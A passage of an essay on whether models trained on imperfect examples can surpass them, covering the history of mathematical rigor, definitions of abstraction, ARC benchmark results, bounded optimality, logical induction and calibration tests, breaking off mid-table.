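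Thurston's essay should be used as evidence with some caution. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people often forget it was partly a defense of his own work. In *As Thurston Says*, Hanna and Larvor (2020) object to drawing general conclusions from quotations by famous mathematicians, and they review studies that found mathematicians' opinions about their own practice to be diverse and unstable.

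### Why informal proofs mostly hold up

In *Reliability of mathematical inference* (2019), Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and logician at Carnegie Mellon University, looks for an explanation of mathematicians' reliability that does not depend on anyone's testimony. He accepts the usual view that an informal proof is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. But a single bad step ruins a formal proof. Suppose a reader has a 1% chance of misjudging each step. The chance of judging all n steps correctly is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 steps, under 14% for 200 and under 2% for 400. Even a simple result in number theory can take thousands of steps when written out in full. By this arithmetic, mathematicians should hardly ever get a proof right. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) starts from the same paradox.

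Avigad answers that a proof is not a long series of steps that are all equally likely to fail. Someone who has read *Pride and Prejudice* can say a good deal about the characters' motives but not how many times the letter "p" occurs, and he suggests that judging a proof is more like describing the motives than counting the letters. Mathematicians divide proofs into lemmas, small results that a reader can check separately and repair without disturbing the rest. They reuse arguments the reader already knows, so that only the differences need attention. They also tend to state a lemma in the most general form they can. A stronger claim is more likely to be false, but readers can find a counterexample more easily if it is, and an error that is easy to spot does less harm.

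Having several independent ways to reach a result also makes reasoning more reliable. If three methods each have a 25% chance of failing, all three fail only one time in 64. This may partly explain why the early calculus held up. Thurston lists seven ways of thinking about a derivative, of which the ε-δ definition is only one. Others include the slope of a tangent line, the speed of a moving object, and what a curve looks like under an increasingly powerful microscope. Someone who got a slope of 2x by Newton's method could check it against a careful drawing. But the one-in-64 figure holds only if the failures are independent, and colleagues who share the same intuitions, as members of a close-knit school often do, may all miss the same mistake.

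Brendan Larvor replied in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* that Avigad's strategies fit rival accounts of correctness equally well. He seems right. The strategies would catch errors whether or not a correct proof must be formalizable, so their success does not show that mathematicians were unknowingly following a formal criterion. This hardly matters for Zhu's question, because on either account people without an explicit formal criterion had practical ways to keep their error rate low.

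These methods work less well on very large proofs. When Hales submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture to the *Annals*, the referees took more than four years to begin work in earnest, and they warned that they lacked the resources to vouch for its computer code. So Hales set out to produce the formal version, as Avigad recounts in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*.

### What rigor does to intuition

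Terence Tao, also a Fields medalist, describes how the unwritten standard changes as a student learns (reproduced in Daly, 2016, *Computational Math and Terence Tao's three stages of mathematics*). In the pre-rigorous stage, students learn calculus through slopes and areas, with plenty of hand-waving. In the rigorous stage, they relearn it with ε and δ, and learn to handle abstract objects without worrying much about what they mean. In the post-rigorous stage, they return to intuition and work quickly and loosely, but can turn their work into a rigorous argument when asked.

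*Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013) quotes Tao's view that rigor should be used "to destroy bad intuition while clarifying and elevating good intuition". The essay compares rigor to scaffolding and to an opponent whom the student gradually internalizes. A formal standard can therefore improve people's informal judgment even when they don't apply it explicitly.

Tao also observes in *There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs* that an expert's argument may contain several small errors that cancel one another and still be sound as a whole. Berkeley made a very similar accusation against the calculus, but Tao's expert can go back and write the argument out correctly, which nobody could do for the calculus in 1734. Newton had superb intuition but had not gone through a rigorous stage of training, because none existed yet. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, discusses published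 proofs that turned out to be flawed but that mathematicians could mend because the overall plan was robust.

### Rules that somebody has to apply

Lewis Carroll's puzzle, which Ryle adapted in his example of the pupil, suggests that even a complete written standard could not have made this kind of judgment unnecessary. In Carroll's 1895 original, the pupil is a tortoise, the teacher is Achilles, and the argument comes from Euclid. Each time Achilles supplies a further truth linking the premises to the conclusion, the tortoise has him write it in his notebook as another premise and then asks why the conclusion should follow from the longer list.

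The regress in Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise applies to Frege's rules as it does to Euclid's. A written rule of inference is just another sentence for Achilles to add to his notebook until a person or a machine acts on it. A proof assistant stops the regress by carrying out the step, but its programmers still had to judge that the code does what the rule requires, and at some point they made that judgment without consulting another rule.

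Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation shows how this kind of judgment produced a formal definition. People had followed recipes for calculation for thousands of years and could recognize them. But proving that a problem has no such recipe requires a definition that covers every possible recipe, and nobody had one that was clearly right.

Turing asked what a human clerk does when calculating by rule. The clerk writes symbols on paper, which Turing imagined as a strip of squares. The number of different symbols must be finite, because otherwise some would be too alike to tell apart. The clerk can take in only a few squares at a glance, which is why people have to count the digits when comparing two long rows of 9s. The clerk also has a limited number of states of mind. The current state and the visible symbols together determine the next step, which is always simple, such as changing a symbol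 or looking at a nearby square. Turing then described a machine that does only these things. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) distinguishes this step, turning a clerk with a rulebook into a mathematical object, from generating or verifying a proof.

Using the definition, Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of formal logic, whether it is provable. He acknowledged that he could not prove the definition itself right, because it had to match an informal idea. He argued for it by appealing to intuition, showing that a different-looking definition was equivalent, and giving many examples of numbers his machines could compute. Alonzo Church had already proposed an equivalent definition. The logician Kurt Gödel had not found Church's definition convincing, but he accepted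 Turing's because he thought the analysis of the clerk captured what people had meant all along.

### What this means for the ceiling

Cauchy, Frege and Turing each learned from people who lacked the definition he later supplied. They studied imperfect examples and developed better standards than the people who wrote those examples. Learning from examples therefore does not impose a fixed limit on a learner's standards.

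The ceiling claim covers only models trained to reproduce their examples, and these men did more than reproduce what they had read. They and their predecessors ran into contradictions, tried awkward cases and had to answer critics like Berkeley. The history is therefore evidence against any ceiling on learners who can also find out that they are wrong, but it doesn't show what imitation can do by itself. It is less reassuring about Zhu's larger worry, reasoning that has to be right the first time. Mathematicians took about two hundred years to get from Newton's calculus to Frege's definition, and for most of that time a mistake had few consequences beyond the need to correct it.

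## Can a model learn to form good abstractions without a definition of one?

Turing's model of a clerk doing calculations was an abstraction. It left out details such as handwriting, boredom and breaks, and it worked on new cases, since it also covers computers that nobody had built in 1936.

An abstraction can look fine and still fail on new cases. A child who has met three dogs, all with red collars, might decide that a dog is an animal with a red collar. The child will name dogs correctly, and nobody will notice anything wrong, until a dog without a red collar comes along.

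### Attempts at a definition

Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, a good abstraction is one that makes the data short to write down. The description has two parts, a rule H and whatever H fails to predict about the data D. The best rule minimizes L(H) + L(D | H), where L is a length in bits.

Suppose someone wants to describe a row of 64 tiles, each black or white. The colors alternate, except that tiles 20, 40 and 60 are the wrong color. Listing each exception takes 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64, and saying how many exceptions there are takes another 6. The length of a rule depends on the language it is written in, and the lengths here are for an imaginary language.

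| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 2 | 64 | 66 |
| Colors alternate | 12 | 6 + 3 × 6 = 24 | 36 |
| Colors alternate, but every twentieth tile is wrong | 22 | 6 | 28 |

The third rule wins because it uses 10 extra bits to save 18. If the wrong tiles were 7, 12 and 51, no short addition to the rule would cover them, and the second rule would win. The method therefore gives a reason to call some details a pattern and others noise.

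But the ranking can depend on the language. Switching languages changes a description's length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. That hardly matters for a million tiles, but it can change the ranking for 64. Also, in a fully general language, no program can always find the shortest description. The method ignores purpose too. A cardiologist looking at a heartbeat trace may care most about three odd beats, which this method would treat as exceptions to a good rule.

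Causal abstraction starts from what happens when someone changes a variable. Total cholesterol, for example, is the sum of several kinds, including LDL and HDL. More LDL raises the risk of heart disease, while more HDL does not, so raising total cholesterol by a given amount has no single effect on that risk. This makes total cholesterol a poor abstraction for predicting what a treatment will do.

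The formal version compares a detailed model with a summary of it. A map τ translates detailed states into summary states, and a map ω translates changes to the detailed model into changes to the summary. For every permitted change i, applying i to the detailed model and then translating the outcome with τ must give the same result as applying ω(i) to the summary.

Researchers can test claims about how a neural network works by copying internal values from one run into another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it adds the first two and stores their sum in a certain group of units. That sum would be 3 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and 9 for the inputs 4, 5 and 6. The researcher copies those units' values from the second run into the first. If the claim is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12.

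This test detects unfaithful summaries but doesn't identify useful ones. A summary with only one state, "something is going on," passes trivially, and so does a complete copy of the detailed model. Someone still has to choose which changes matter and how much detail to keep.

John Wentworth and David Lorell's natural latents are an attempt to explain why different minds might arrive at the same abstractions. A latent is a quantity that a reasoner infers instead of observing directly. Imagine 2,000 flips of a bent coin, split into two halves X₁ and X₂. The coin's bias Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

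- Once someone knows Λ, the first half of the flips is no further help in predicting the second, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Either half alone is enough to work out Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell proved from these conditions that any other quantity that accounts for the link between the two halves must contain the information in Λ. So two people who explain the flips in quite different terms should both have the coin's bias somewhere in their explanations. If many human concepts are natural latents, AI systems might well learn them too.

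However, many useful facts are not natural latents. If the combination of a safe is written only on a slip of paper, nobody could work it out from the rest of the room. A natural latent of the room would leave the combination out, but a causal abstraction meant for opening the safe would have to keep it. Researchers have not agreed on how to choose between these abstractions, and they have not accepted any of the three definitions as a criterion of good abstraction.

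### Puzzles that call for abstraction

Developers test abstraction without a criterion for good abstractions, mostly with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by removing the smallest shape or extending each line to the edge. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The answer key contains only the finished grid, so the score doesn't depend on how the solver reached it.

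ARC-AGI-2 has the same format with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The last column below comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The other scores are from the November 2026 leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 with adapter | ARC-AGI-3 standard |
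|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Progress was fast. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), though untrained people could solve every task. In 2026, Claude Opus 5 raised the record on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

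The last two columns differ mainly in how much of its earlier work the model retains. In the standard setup, it retains only the notes it saves. The adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. These two settings tripled an older model's score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A low score in the standard setup can therefore mean that a model found the right rule but didn't retain it.

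ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more direct evidence of abstraction. GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of the model in the table, wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that shows how a solver can work without a definition of a good abstraction. Its agents guess a game's rules, try a few moves to test each guess, and keep files of the guesses they have confirmed or ruled out. This lets them find out when they are wrong, as the mathematicians who repaired the calculus could. The system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with no training on the test games.

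A solver that comes closer to using a formal criterion has done much worse. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that searches for the rule that best compresses the examples. It uses very little compute, about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, but it solved only 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. Compression may still explain what makes a rule good, since the program can fail simply because its search never reaches the right rule.

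### Which rule did the model use?

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different." They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and compared the models with people who had solved the same puzzles in an earlier study. They then sorted the stated rules into those the puzzle's designers intended, those that fit the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples.

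In one puzzle, the solver has to delete the top and bottom objects. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only," and Claude gave much the same rule. Gemini sorted the objects by size, broke ties using the arbitrary digit that represents each color in the text version of the puzzle, and deleted the first two. Its rule happened to fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

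Other unintended rules gave the right answer. The task in one puzzle was to find the color in the middle. Claude found the colors that appeared least often, put their numbers in order and took the second smallest, which happened to be the middle color.

The table gives results for models that could also write and run Python code. Its last column shows the share of correct answers that came with an unintended or wrong rule. This share is based on text puzzles for models and image puzzles for people.

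| Solver | Right answers, text | Right answers, images | Right answer, but not the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 27.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 18.6% |
| People | not tested | 73% | 7.3% |

Unintended rules that fit the examples account for 20.9 of o3's 27.2 points, and wrong rules account for the rest. On text puzzles, o3 therefore slightly outscored people but was much less likely to have found the idea behind the puzzle. The human score counts only first attempts. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives earlier figures of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4.

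With images, by contrast, the accuracy scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but solved only 29.2%, and Gemini stated it for 23.5% but solved 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. In many of these cases, they had the right abstraction but could not read the grid accurately enough to apply it.

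The table makes the comparison with people look more reliable than it is. People saw colors rather than digits, so they couldn't use the digits as a shortcut. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might have done so if they had worked from text. The team also couldn't classify 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers. If all of those rules were shortcuts, which seems unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

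A stated rule may also differ from what the model did, so the team compared rules with grids and found that they matched more than 90% of the time. But the rules were not very stable. When the team ran some of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55% of them. This suggests that a model does not have one fixed abstraction for each puzzle.

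Judging the rules required a pre-formal standard. Four annotators working independently agreed on about 85% of the rules, which is good agreement but far from what a mechanical test would produce. Minimum description length depends on the language used to describe the rules, so it doesn't offer a neutral verdict. "Take the middle color" is much shorter than Claude's rule, but the advantage shrinks in a language designed for sorting and counting digits, and the models received the puzzles as digits.

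A more practical test is to replace every digit with a symbol such as & or #, which should make no difference because the intended rules don't depend on the digits. Beger and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, and GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. This is the kind of check recommended in work on causal abstraction, and running it didn't require an agreed definition of abstraction.

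### Newer models and harder checks

A person who has understood a rule can usually do more than apply it once. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, could do the same. For each of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new input-output pairs followed it, invent an example, repair a broken one, and work backward from an output to a possible input. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in their standard form, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles made for the study, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

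Some of this drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time if the results were independent. The study therefore includes a fairer comparison on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when given one test five times. Using a rule in a new way is therefore harder than using it again in the same way, but by much less than the overall drop suggests. Nobody measured how often people would pass all five tests, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort.

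Some models wrote a correct program for a rule and then, in a separate conversation, misjudged examples of the same rule. The second conversation did not include the program, so they had to work out the rule again. A person who had written the program would probably remember it.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested whether models could apply a rule reliably. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and gave them to open-weight models. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. Someone who understood every rule but made mistakes on 3% of grids would get all ten right about 74% of the time. The model did well on puzzles about position, with 83% of answers right for "center," but got only 33% right for "count."

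Mondorf and colleagues found signs of real abstraction inside the network. They compared its internal activity on puzzles that required the same operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, with its activity on puzzles that required different ones. Activity was more similar for the same operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and controlling for how the grids looked barely changed this. The finding is a correlation, so it does not establish that the model uses these groupings to solve puzzles.

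The same study has the clearest evidence that examples alone can improve an abstraction. A small network trained from scratch on three examples of each rule got all ten test grids right for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58%, more than any of the large models had managed from three. The extra examples ruled out shortcuts that the first three had allowed, just as meeting more dogs would stop the child from relying on the red collar. But the network needed far more examples than people usually do.

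### What a right answer is worth

A right answer rules out only the rules that would have produced a different grid. The o3 results show roughly how much this narrows the possibilities. Across all the text puzzles, o3 gave the intended rule about 57% of the time, compared with 73% when its answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. A right answer was therefore some evidence of the intended abstraction, though fairly weak, and a wrong answer on a text puzzle was strong evidence against it.

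Ten right answers on varied grids are much stronger evidence, especially if someone chose the grids to make likely shortcuts fail. Even then, the test covers only the shortcuts that someone thought of or that happened to come up. Go programs that could beat professionals have lost to deliberately strange play for a similar reason.

Models have clearly learned to form useful abstractions without a definition of a good one, since nothing else plausibly explains scores above 90% on unfamiliar ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Zhu's no-guarantee claim still matters, because a score doesn't show where a model's rule will stop working. The three studies that examined more than scores used older or smaller models than those with the top scores in November 2026. The top models may rely on shortcuts much less often, but their grid scores alone can't show whether they do.

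## Can a model learn to reason well under limits without a theory of it?

Researchers disagree about which definition of abstraction is right, but for reasoning with limited time, the usual theory is probability theory, which sets a standard nobody can meet. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeys the rule must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the reasoner must give it no chance. Someone who has not worked out the digit would sensibly say 10%, but the theory forbids that answer whether the claim is true or false.

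Matt Leifer called this a pseudo-problem in a comment on Aaronson's *Stuff That's Happened* (2016). In his reading, rational people need only avoid bets that they *believe* are certain to lose, so a mathematician could bet on the Riemann hypothesis, still open at the time, without being irrational.

Leifer's reading removes the contradiction, but it also lets a person be 99% sure, for no reason, that some remote digit of π is a 9. Most people would distrust that person's judgment, and a standard for limited reasoners ought to explain why.

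### The best program a machine can run

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) applies the standard of optimality to an agent's program rather than to each of its actions. A perfectly rational chess player makes the best move every time. A program could find that move by searching to the end of the game, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would run out of time and lose. Choosing the best way to think about each move doesn't solve the problem, because that also takes time, often more than choosing the move itself.

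A bounded-optimal agent instead runs the best program available to its machine:

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, E is the set of situations it may face, and V is program l's average score in them. Slow thinking delays action, so V already includes any loss from the delay.

Some program always meets this standard. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs. That number is finite, so at least one of them must score best at tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian said they could not yet identify that program.

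The best program is known for simpler machines, such as a mail sorter that chooses among several ways of reading an address. If each second of running time reduces the reward by a fixed amount c, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest q − ct, where q is the procedure's average reward and t is its running time. Suppose a quick scan takes 1 second and has an average reward of 0.80, while a careful reading takes 4 seconds and has an average reward of 0.95. If c is 0.02, the careful reading is better, with a net reward of 0.87 compared with 0.78 for the quick scan. If c is 0.10, the quick scan is better, with 0.70 compared with 0.55.

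The best procedure also depends on how certain the deadline is. In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A sorter that knows it has 10 seconds should run the slowest and earn 0.7. But if the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in those 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time and earns 0.21 on average. The 5-second procedure finishes in time half the time and earns 0.25 on average.

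This standard suits trained neural networks surprisingly well. Russell and Subramanian thought the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating, and they did not require anyone to understand it. Training a network of a fixed size to earn a high score is a rough search for a bounded-optimal program, though usually nobody can show that the search found the best one. People must also choose V and E. The definition requires only that a program score well in the chosen situations, and doesn't specify what makes its reasoning good.

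### Prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant's team at MIRI wanted a standard for the beliefs themselves. They imagined a market for shares in mathematical sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.30 represents 30% confidence. Each day the market sets new prices, and a theorem prover slowly adds to the list of proved sentences.

A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount.

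Suppose the market prices a sentence at $0.55 and its negation at $0.35. A trader who buys one share of each pays $0.90. Exactly one of them is true, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains $0.10. Repeating this every day for 1,000 days earns $100 with no risk of loss, and the trader doesn't need to know what the sentence means. A market that left this gap open forever would fail the criterion, so the two prices must eventually add up to $1. The same test works on any system that states probabilities, and developers can also use such consistency checks in training.

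Traders can exploit other faults too. If a price kept swinging between $0.40 and $0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. If the market priced "this digit of π is a 7" well above $0.10 for one remote digit after another, a trader could keep selling those shares at a profit, assuming no efficient method predicts the digits.

The most impressive guarantee is that a market that meets the criterion learns to price theorems that are easy to list but hard to prove near $1 long before their proofs are found. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones. Their criterion formalizes this kind of trust, which mathematicians had long relied on informally.

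The argument for the criterion resembles Turing's argument for his definition of computation. Nobody had agreed on what would count as a solution, so Garrabrant's team collected 17 properties that people had wanted in a good reasoner with limited time. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures part of the informal idea of good reasoning.

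The exercise also showed that the informal idea was inconsistent, which people discovered only by writing their wishes down precisely. One of the 17 wishes was that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a general claim should become certain of it. No computable method can do this and also have fully consistent beliefs in the limit.

### How the known algorithm works, and how slowly

Each day, the algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one large trader, with a budget that limits each one's losses. It then searches for prices at which the large trader could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. The large trader's total gains therefore never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so none of them can.

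Suitable prices exist only if traders change their orders smoothly as prices change. For example, the sentence "My price today is below $0.50" is true and worth buying at $0.49, but false and worth selling at $0.50. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable, but a trader who switches gradually will do neither at some price in between.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls this work the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty, but it has little practical use. The algorithm finds prices by brute-force search, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal". They give no exact figure, partly because the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices.

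The guarantees also hold only in the long run, and nobody can compute how long that is. A rule that gave the day by which the market would reach any chosen confidence in any theorem could be used to test mechanically whether a sentence is provable. Turing's 1936 results rule out such a test. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and does not estimate how much computation a given task needs.

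A market could even leave the $0.10 gap open for a million days and still meet the criterion, as long as it closed the gap afterward. The trader would have made a finite profit of $100,000. This is a serious weakness for Zhu's purpose, because a market that meets the criterion can be badly wrong on any given day.

### From beliefs to decisions

The criterion covers only beliefs. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to choices. Suppose one option pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Standard decision theory recommends working out the digit before choosing, but nobody can do that, and most people would take the 0.6.

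In their theory, an agent faces such choices repeatedly and estimates its reward each time. In the long run, its estimates must not be too high on average. The agent must also consider rival strategies, each of which specifies an option and a predicted reward. If a strategy's predictions keep exceeding the agent's own estimates, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if its results fall further and further short of its predictions.

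These rules produce the sensible choice. An agent that takes the sure payment x and expects x always gets what it expects. One that takes the digit and expects slightly less than 0.5 gets at least that on average, if the digits are in effect random. The agent can't keep rejecting either strategy, so it must come to expect at least the larger of x and 0.5. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn that much, which it can do only by taking the sure payment whenever x is above 0.5. The theory also covers choices whose payoffs depend on a prediction of what the agent will do.

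Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that no theory like theirs can determine how best to use ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem, or what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agent learns to treat remote digits of π as fair coin flips, but it may not do so at first. Like a trained model, it improves through repeated trials.

### Knowing when not to answer

Logical inductors were not meant for practical use, so evidence about practice has to come from models trained without such a criterion. The firm Artificial Analysis tests how well these models recognize the limits of their knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including some that a model should decline to answer if it doesn't know the answer.

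The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining scores zero. A model with a chance p of being right can expect p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 points, from answering, so it should answer only when p is above 50%. On an ordinary test, where wrong answers aren't penalized, it should always guess. The main score is a narrower test than full calibration, because it checks only whether models can tell if their chance of being right is above 50%.

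A second measure, the "hallucination rate", is the share of questions without a right answer on which the model gave a wrong one instead of declining or answering only in part. The late-2026 figures differ enormously:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% |
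| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | not given | 4% |

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). All four models are highly capable, so general ability alone is not enough for a model to recognize what it doesn't know. The Gemini results also show that a model can learn to decline most questions it would get wrong without being given a theory of how to reason about its own knowledge.

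A low rate is not enough, however, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. On one Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The same leaderboard shows the opposite problem. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but a main score of only 43, so it must have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. When it didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one nearly three-quarters of the time instead of declining.

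Models have improved since the test began. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at launch that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Across 86 models, it found almost no difference between scores on the published questions and the private ones, so any leak of the published questions into training data probably did not raise scores much.

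The test is about facts, and thinking longer won't give a model a fact it never learned. But it can reduce logical uncertainty. A model that recognizes gaps in its factual knowledge might still misjudge whether another minute's work would solve a problem.

### When more thinking pays

Russell and Subramanian's rule for the mail sorter suggests a way to judge thinking effort. More thinking is worthwhile until the improvement in the answer no longer justifies the extra time and computation. A model overthinks if it continues past that point and underthinks if it stops sooner.

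On factual questions, the highest effort settings barely seem worth using. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.5's accuracy at 57% on its "xhigh" setting and 56% on "high". Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy was 67% at maximum effort and 66% one setting lower. On the main score, GPT-6 Astra got 43 at "xhigh" and 44 at "high". Differences of one point could be chance, but extra thinking takes time and costs money, so on these questions it looks like overthinking. Harder mathematics could easily give a different result, because there a model can work out what it doesn't remember.

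The user chose the effort setting in these comparisons. A better test of judgment would measure how sensibly a model divides a fixed amount of thinking between easy and hard questions.

Thinking longer also fails to help a model that hasn't learned to use its evidence. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models doing a flight-booking task learned little about a customer after the first choice they saw, and prompting them to reason step by step made no meaningful difference. Giving them 30 rounds of evidence instead of five didn't help either. Training them on examples from a reasoner that follows a formal standard did help.

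### Learning from a formally correct reasoner

The formal standard here is Bayes' rule, which says how to revise probabilities when new evidence arrives. We have some reason to expect language models to follow it without special training. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reviews work showing that as networks get larger, the methods they learn for using examples in a prompt get closer to Bayesian ones. But *Everything Is Prediction* notes that real language models only partly pass formal tests of this. For example, their predictions can change when the same examples appear in a different order.

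In the task Qiu's team used, an assistant sees three flights, recommends one and then learns which one the customer wanted. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The customer may have a strong or weak preference for high or low values of each feature, or no preference, which gives 624 simulated customers. After each of five rounds, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

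Because there are so few possible customers, a simple program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. This program, the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 as equally likely. After each choice, it updates the probability of each possible customer:

P(customer | choice) ∝ P(choice | customer) × P(customer)

If the customer turns down a cheap flight with two stops for an expensive nonstop one, the program lowers the probability that the customer cares mostly about price. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. People who tried the task improved from 39% to 47%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 45% to 51%. The smallest models barely improved. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often assume something simple, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

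The team then trained two versions of each of three small models by imitation. One version copied an assistant that always recommended the flight the customer wanted, and the other copied the Bayesian Assistant, including its many wrong guesses. Both versions trained on ten five-round conversations for each simulated customer. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations, and its last two columns are for tasks that none of these models had trained on.

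| Model and training | Flights, round 1 | Flights, round 5 | Hotels, final round | Web shopping, final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, right answers | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
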